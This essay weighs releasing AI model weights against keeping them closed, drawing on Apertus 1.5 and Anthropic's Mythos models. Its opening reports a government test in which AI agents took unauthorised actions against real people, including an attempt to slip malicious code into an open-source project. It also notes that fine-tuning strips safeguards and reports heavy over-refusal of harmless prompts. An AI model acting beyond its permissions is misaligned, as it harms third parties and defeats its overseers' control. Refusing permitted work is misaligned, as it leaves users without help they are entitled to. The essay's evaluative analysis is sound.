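Outsiders can also examine a closed model if its developer gives them access. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute set seven models a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and misuse filters off (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). The institute found that in 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*).

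In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The project's developer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute noted that its test conditions differed from commercial use. It then searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

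The test is good evidence that a serious audit does not need public weights, since the institute found alarming behaviour by watching what the models did. But most outsiders could not have run this test. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, and Fable 5, the related model it sells to the public, has filters.

Access of this kind depends on the developer's consent, and a developer can set narrow terms. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 using only the company's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic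 has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

Anthropic seems to have behaved well here, but readers had to rely on it to do so. If a developer vetoes a review or never invites a critic, the public may not hear of it. Otroshi Shahreza sent the Apertus team the results before publication, but did not need the team's permission to test the model or publish.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including how they respected opt-outs. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) sets out a way to grade these summaries on whether each entry is clear, accurate and consistent with the developer's other documents. Anyone can compare a summary with those documents, but it is hard to judge its accuracy without the training data, which an auditor would also need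 in order to search for leaked benchmark questions.

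## Do the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks?

Whether a developer should release a model's weights depends mostly on what the model can do that other downloadable models can't. Apertus 1.5 offers modest benefits and seems to add little risk, so its developers were probably right to publish it. The case for releasing weights is much weaker for a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April 2026.

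### The case for keeping weights closed

Nobody can recall published weights. A developer who finds a dangerous ability after release can take down the official download, but other people will still have copies and can share them. The developer of a closed model can correct or withdraw it for every user on the same day.

The Apertus team already faces a mild version of this problem. On the model's download page, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative promises new weights at least twice a year, partly to deal with requests to delete personal data. It strongly advises users to update every six months but can't make them, so any personal data that one version has memorised will stay in the old copies.

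Users must also share their contact details and accept a use policy before they download Apertus, but a determined person can get a copy from somebody else. Licences are hard to enforce too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence forbade military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

People who have a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, so those safeguards offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues add that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

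The developer also can't see what people do with a model they run on their own machines. A company that runs a closed model can notice a customer who keeps asking for help with malware, close the account and tighten its filters.

While a developer controls a model's weights, it can limit who uses the model and how. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better it was at finding them in practice. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent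 some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic could not have done any of this with published weights. Attackers would have received the model on the same day as the people trying to fix their software, and could have run it without the later safeguards. The drawback is that one company decided which organisations counted as defenders, and everyone else had to wait. But a developer can't withdraw weights after publishing them, so waiting keeps both options open. That seems to me the best argument for caution, and it holds even though, as Özcan and colleagues concede, nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models.

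### What users get from Apertus

People who have downloaded a model can keep using it if its developer raises prices, changes the product or leaves the market. Eamonn Maguire, who directs AI at the Swiss technology company Proton, doesn't want another ten years of dependence on foreign AI. Anchisi (2026) reports in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that Proton now offers Apertus 1.5 as an option in Lumo, an assistant with tens of millions of users.

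Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus on its own hardware to prepare local political news for a daily newsletter. According to the EPFL AI Center, Bajour's journalists also use an Apertus-based tool to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts and compare what politicians said with what they later did. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

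Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026, but downloads are a poor measure of use. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative versions. AI Singapore made one of those versions for Southeast Asian languages.

Most of these users could have kept their data in-house with a different open-weight model. Ticino could run Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen on its own machines, and no document would leave the canton. So releasing Apertus cannot be credited with every benefit of open weights. Apertus adds a public record of its training and a public team that intends to keep improving it. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore cited this record as a reason for choosing Apertus, because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data a model was trained on.

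Lumo may also give the Apertus team feedback from real-world use, which companies with closed models routinely get but the team had never received before. Lumo's users can choose to send anonymised feedback on the model's answers. This won't do much to reveal misuse, since Proton encrypts the conversations and people planning a crime are unlikely to share them. Because the feedback is anonymous, it may also be of limited help with Ilic's 2023 proposal that researchers consider the cultural backgrounds of the people who rate a model's answers.

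### How good is Apertus 1.5?

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leads, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Apertus also trails much smaller models that anyone can download. The table gives results from the technical report that the EPFL AI Center and its partners published in October 2026. All scores are percentages, and the models answered without reasoning at length first.

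| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4 | 66.0 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 52.9 | 65.3 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

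Apertus comes close only on following instructions, and both open-weight models even outperform it on knowledge of Switzerland. The project's home page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, calls Apertus "competitive with top open models" of its size. That description is more accurate for the 8-billion-parameter version, which followed instructions better than every similar-sized model in the comparison, including Qwen's.

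Teo and others who work with Apertus blame part of the gap on openness, because a developer who publishes everything can't use some data. That may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, is also fully open and beats the larger Apertus model on most of these tests with fewer than half as many parameters. With extended reasoning switched on, OLMo scored 78.8 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition, and the larger Apertus scored 21.7 percent.

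The gap is smaller in some everyday uses. *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026), by the Zurich digital agency Liip, compares two versions of the agency's chatbot for questions about the city. One used Apertus and the other used GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Liip asked each the same 20 questions and scored the answers from 1 to 6. Apertus averaged 4.70 and Luna 5.15. The two tied on 12 questions, Luna won six and Apertus won two.

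Apertus did worse than Luna at staying within the city's own documents. In real use, Liip's system scored Apertus 0.56 on this and Luna 0.84. The model may not account for the whole gap, because the Apertus version also used different search software and received half as much source text. Liip gave it less because processing text with Apertus cost about four times as much as with Luna.

### Small languages

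Ilic argued in 2023 that commercial firms would neglect small languages, and Apertus has its best result in one of them, Romansh. Bilingual raters scored translations from German into Sursilvan, a form of Romansh, from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had produced each one. The smaller Apertus 1.5 scored 77.1, up from 51.8 for its predecessor. EuroLLM, a fully open European model almost three times its size, scored 3.5, and a small model from Mistral scored zero. The team recruited the raters from its own authors and their contacts, but it is hard to attribute a gap this large to favoritism.

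The other results are less encouraging. The same raters gave Apertus 34.2 for Bernese German and 28.3 for the dialect of St. Gallen, though the other two models scored lower. On an automatic test that compares a translation with a reference text, Apertus 1.5 scored lower than its predecessor in Swahili, Tamil and Urdu. Gemma 4 31B, from one of the technology giants Ilic had in mind, beat the smaller Apertus in all three languages.

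Gemma is the larger model, so the comparison is uneven. Still, the results suggest that commercial firms serve some smaller languages, and that a public team won't automatically serve them all. Apertus did well in Romansh because its developers trained it specifically to translate the language. Speakers of other small languages need someone willing to do the same for them, and published weights at least allow others to try.

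### Free weights and expensive computers

A free model is of little use to someone who can't afford to run it. The Swiss AI Initiative's instructions for running the larger Apertus model use four specialised chips. A small organisation can rent time on someone else's chips, as Liip did, but may then pay more than it would for a closed service.

Improving a model takes even more money. The Swiss team trained Apertus with public money and computing time. A university without such support can read the published training code but can't repeat the training run. If governments publish models without also paying for computing time, much of the benefit will go to companies that already own data centres.

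The Swiss national supercomputing centre is launching a service through which Swiss academics can use Apertus 1.5, and the Apertus team has released 16 compact models for people with less hardware. But public computing time is limited too. Apertus uses a significant share of it, and Lavrovsky acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about the allocation.

### Marginal risk

A model that can cause harm may still add very little to the harm people can already do. In the OECD's *AI openness*, marginal analysis means asking what risks or benefits sharing the weights adds, compared with keeping the model closed or using existing tools such as search engines. Marginal risk is therefore the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it.

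By this measure, Apertus looks fairly safe to publish. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Before post-training, the larger Apertus 1.5 answered 55.9 percent of its questions correctly and Qwen3.5 27B answered 70.0 percent, so someone looking for dangerous knowledge could get more of it by downloading Qwen. WMDP doesn't test practical skill, which may matter more, but Apertus is weak there too. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus and likes it, says it is not yet at the level of other open-weight models on tasks that require a series of actions.

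Apertus may add some risk where it is unusually good. A model that writes better Romansh than its rivals could also write more convincing scam messages in Romansh. Such scams would do real harm, though little compared with an automated attack on a hospital.

The Apertus team calls the model's limited capability the main defence against misuse and doesn't rely on its refusals. It tested release candidates with their refusals removed to see how useful they would be to someone with bad intentions. A single severe and likely risk could block release. The refusals may burden honest users more than malicious ones. On a set of prompts that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless, the larger model refused 2.9 percent after its first stage of post-training and 67.6 percent by the end.

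Limited capability is a sensible defence of releasing a model's weights, but that defence gets weaker as the model improves. The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027. If that version closes the gap with the best models, the team will need another reason to think release is safe.

The marginal risk of releasing a frontier model's weights depends on how soon another downloadable model will match it. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were between 5 and 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. A gap remains on Amazon's own coding test, where its new open-weight model Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). But Ergo is not the best open-weight model,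 and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests.

By contrast, the first version of Apertus was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out, according to an estimate by Federico Magnolfi, also of Artificialy. Publishing it could hardly have given attackers an ability they lacked.

Releasing Mythos Preview's weights in April 2026 could have helped attackers. Epoch AI judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. If open-weight models normally trail the frontier by about three months, attackers might have gained these abilities about ten months early. This estimate is rough, because the average lag across many tests may not apply to hacking and progress may have sped up. But even a few months' delay would help people fix their software first.

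By the same reasoning, withholding a model's weights only delays the risks. Once someone publishes a model with similar abilities, keeping the older one closed protects very little.

Marginal risk can also mislead over a series of releases. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one published, each release looks acceptable, even if the tenth would have caused alarm at the start. The OECD calls this the "boiling frog" effect and recommends making marginal analysis part of a broader assessment. A developer should also ask how much total harm the model could do, regardless of what its rivals have released.

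### Helping defenders

Advocates of release also argue that defenders can use open models. Ibrahim (2026) says in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that models like Apertus could help people defend against faster and more autonomous cyberattacks, though criminals can exploit the same capabilities. A hospital or a small software project could run such a model privately, without showing its code to a foreign company.

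For now, Apertus is probably too weak to help attackers or defenders much. With a stronger model, the timing of the release matters a great deal, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to find the flaws, write repairs and get people to install them. Giving selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did, lets them start this work sooner. Publishing the weights later would help the defenders Anthropic left out, and many of the worst flaws might be fixed by then.

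### Proposals between the two camps

The OECD divides a model into code, documentation and data, counting the weights as data, and points out that a developer can open each to a different degree. A laboratory could publish its training data and methods while restricting the weights. That would satisfy much of what Ilic asked for in 2023, and outsiders could still investigate where a bias came from.

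Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which the evidence on a model's safety determines how openly its developer may release it. They would allow release when there is credible evidence that developers and governments can manage the risks, and restrict access when there is a credible threat of misuse. This seems right in principle, and Apertus and Mythos Preview could reasonably end up in different tiers.

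Getting developers to agree on the tests is difficult. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A voluntary system won't bind the company most willing to take risks, and even a legal one would apply only within its jurisdiction. Testing also poses a problem for developers who value openness. The Apertus team keeps its criteria for the most dangerous tests private because they could help someone with bad intentions, although it gave outside evaluators access to the models without refusals.

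Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing a model's safeguards exposes less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of such material to see how easily someone could restore the knowledge.

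The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training. By the researchers' measure, that was more than ten times the resistance of existing methods that add safeguards after the main training. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

Filtering the training data is the most promising of the proposals for open weights, since the protection doesn't depend on the user's cooperation. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when they received it in a prompt, as they might from a search tool. The experiment also covered only biology and fairly small models. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming. And if a fully open developer published its filter, it would reveal which documents it considered most dangerous.

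The Apertus team used the WMDP benchmark to measure hazardous knowledge but did not try to lower the score, because the test also partly measures general ability. The score rose by about two points as the model improved. That is tolerable while models with more of this knowledge can already be downloaded, but filtering would be worth trying before the team gets much closer to the frontier.

### What Ilic has answered

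Ilic has argued against the claim that the public can leave AI to companies, and the Romansh results give his argument some support. He helps run the institute behind Apertus, and in that role he has also helped with the problem of computing power in practice, though he is not known to have argued that openness requires public computing.

Ilic is not known to have answered the objections about recall, removable safeguards or the loss of monitoring, or to have commented on marginal risk or whether some models should stay closed. The technical report for Apertus 1.5 lists him as one of 11 advisers and discusses misuse at some length, but his listing doesn't show that he wrote or shaped that part.

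In 2023, Ilic preferred certifying AI in specific applications, but that approach is hard to apply to models whose weights are released. Apertus's developers can't certify every application that strangers will build with it, so they have to judge the model's dangers before they publish it.
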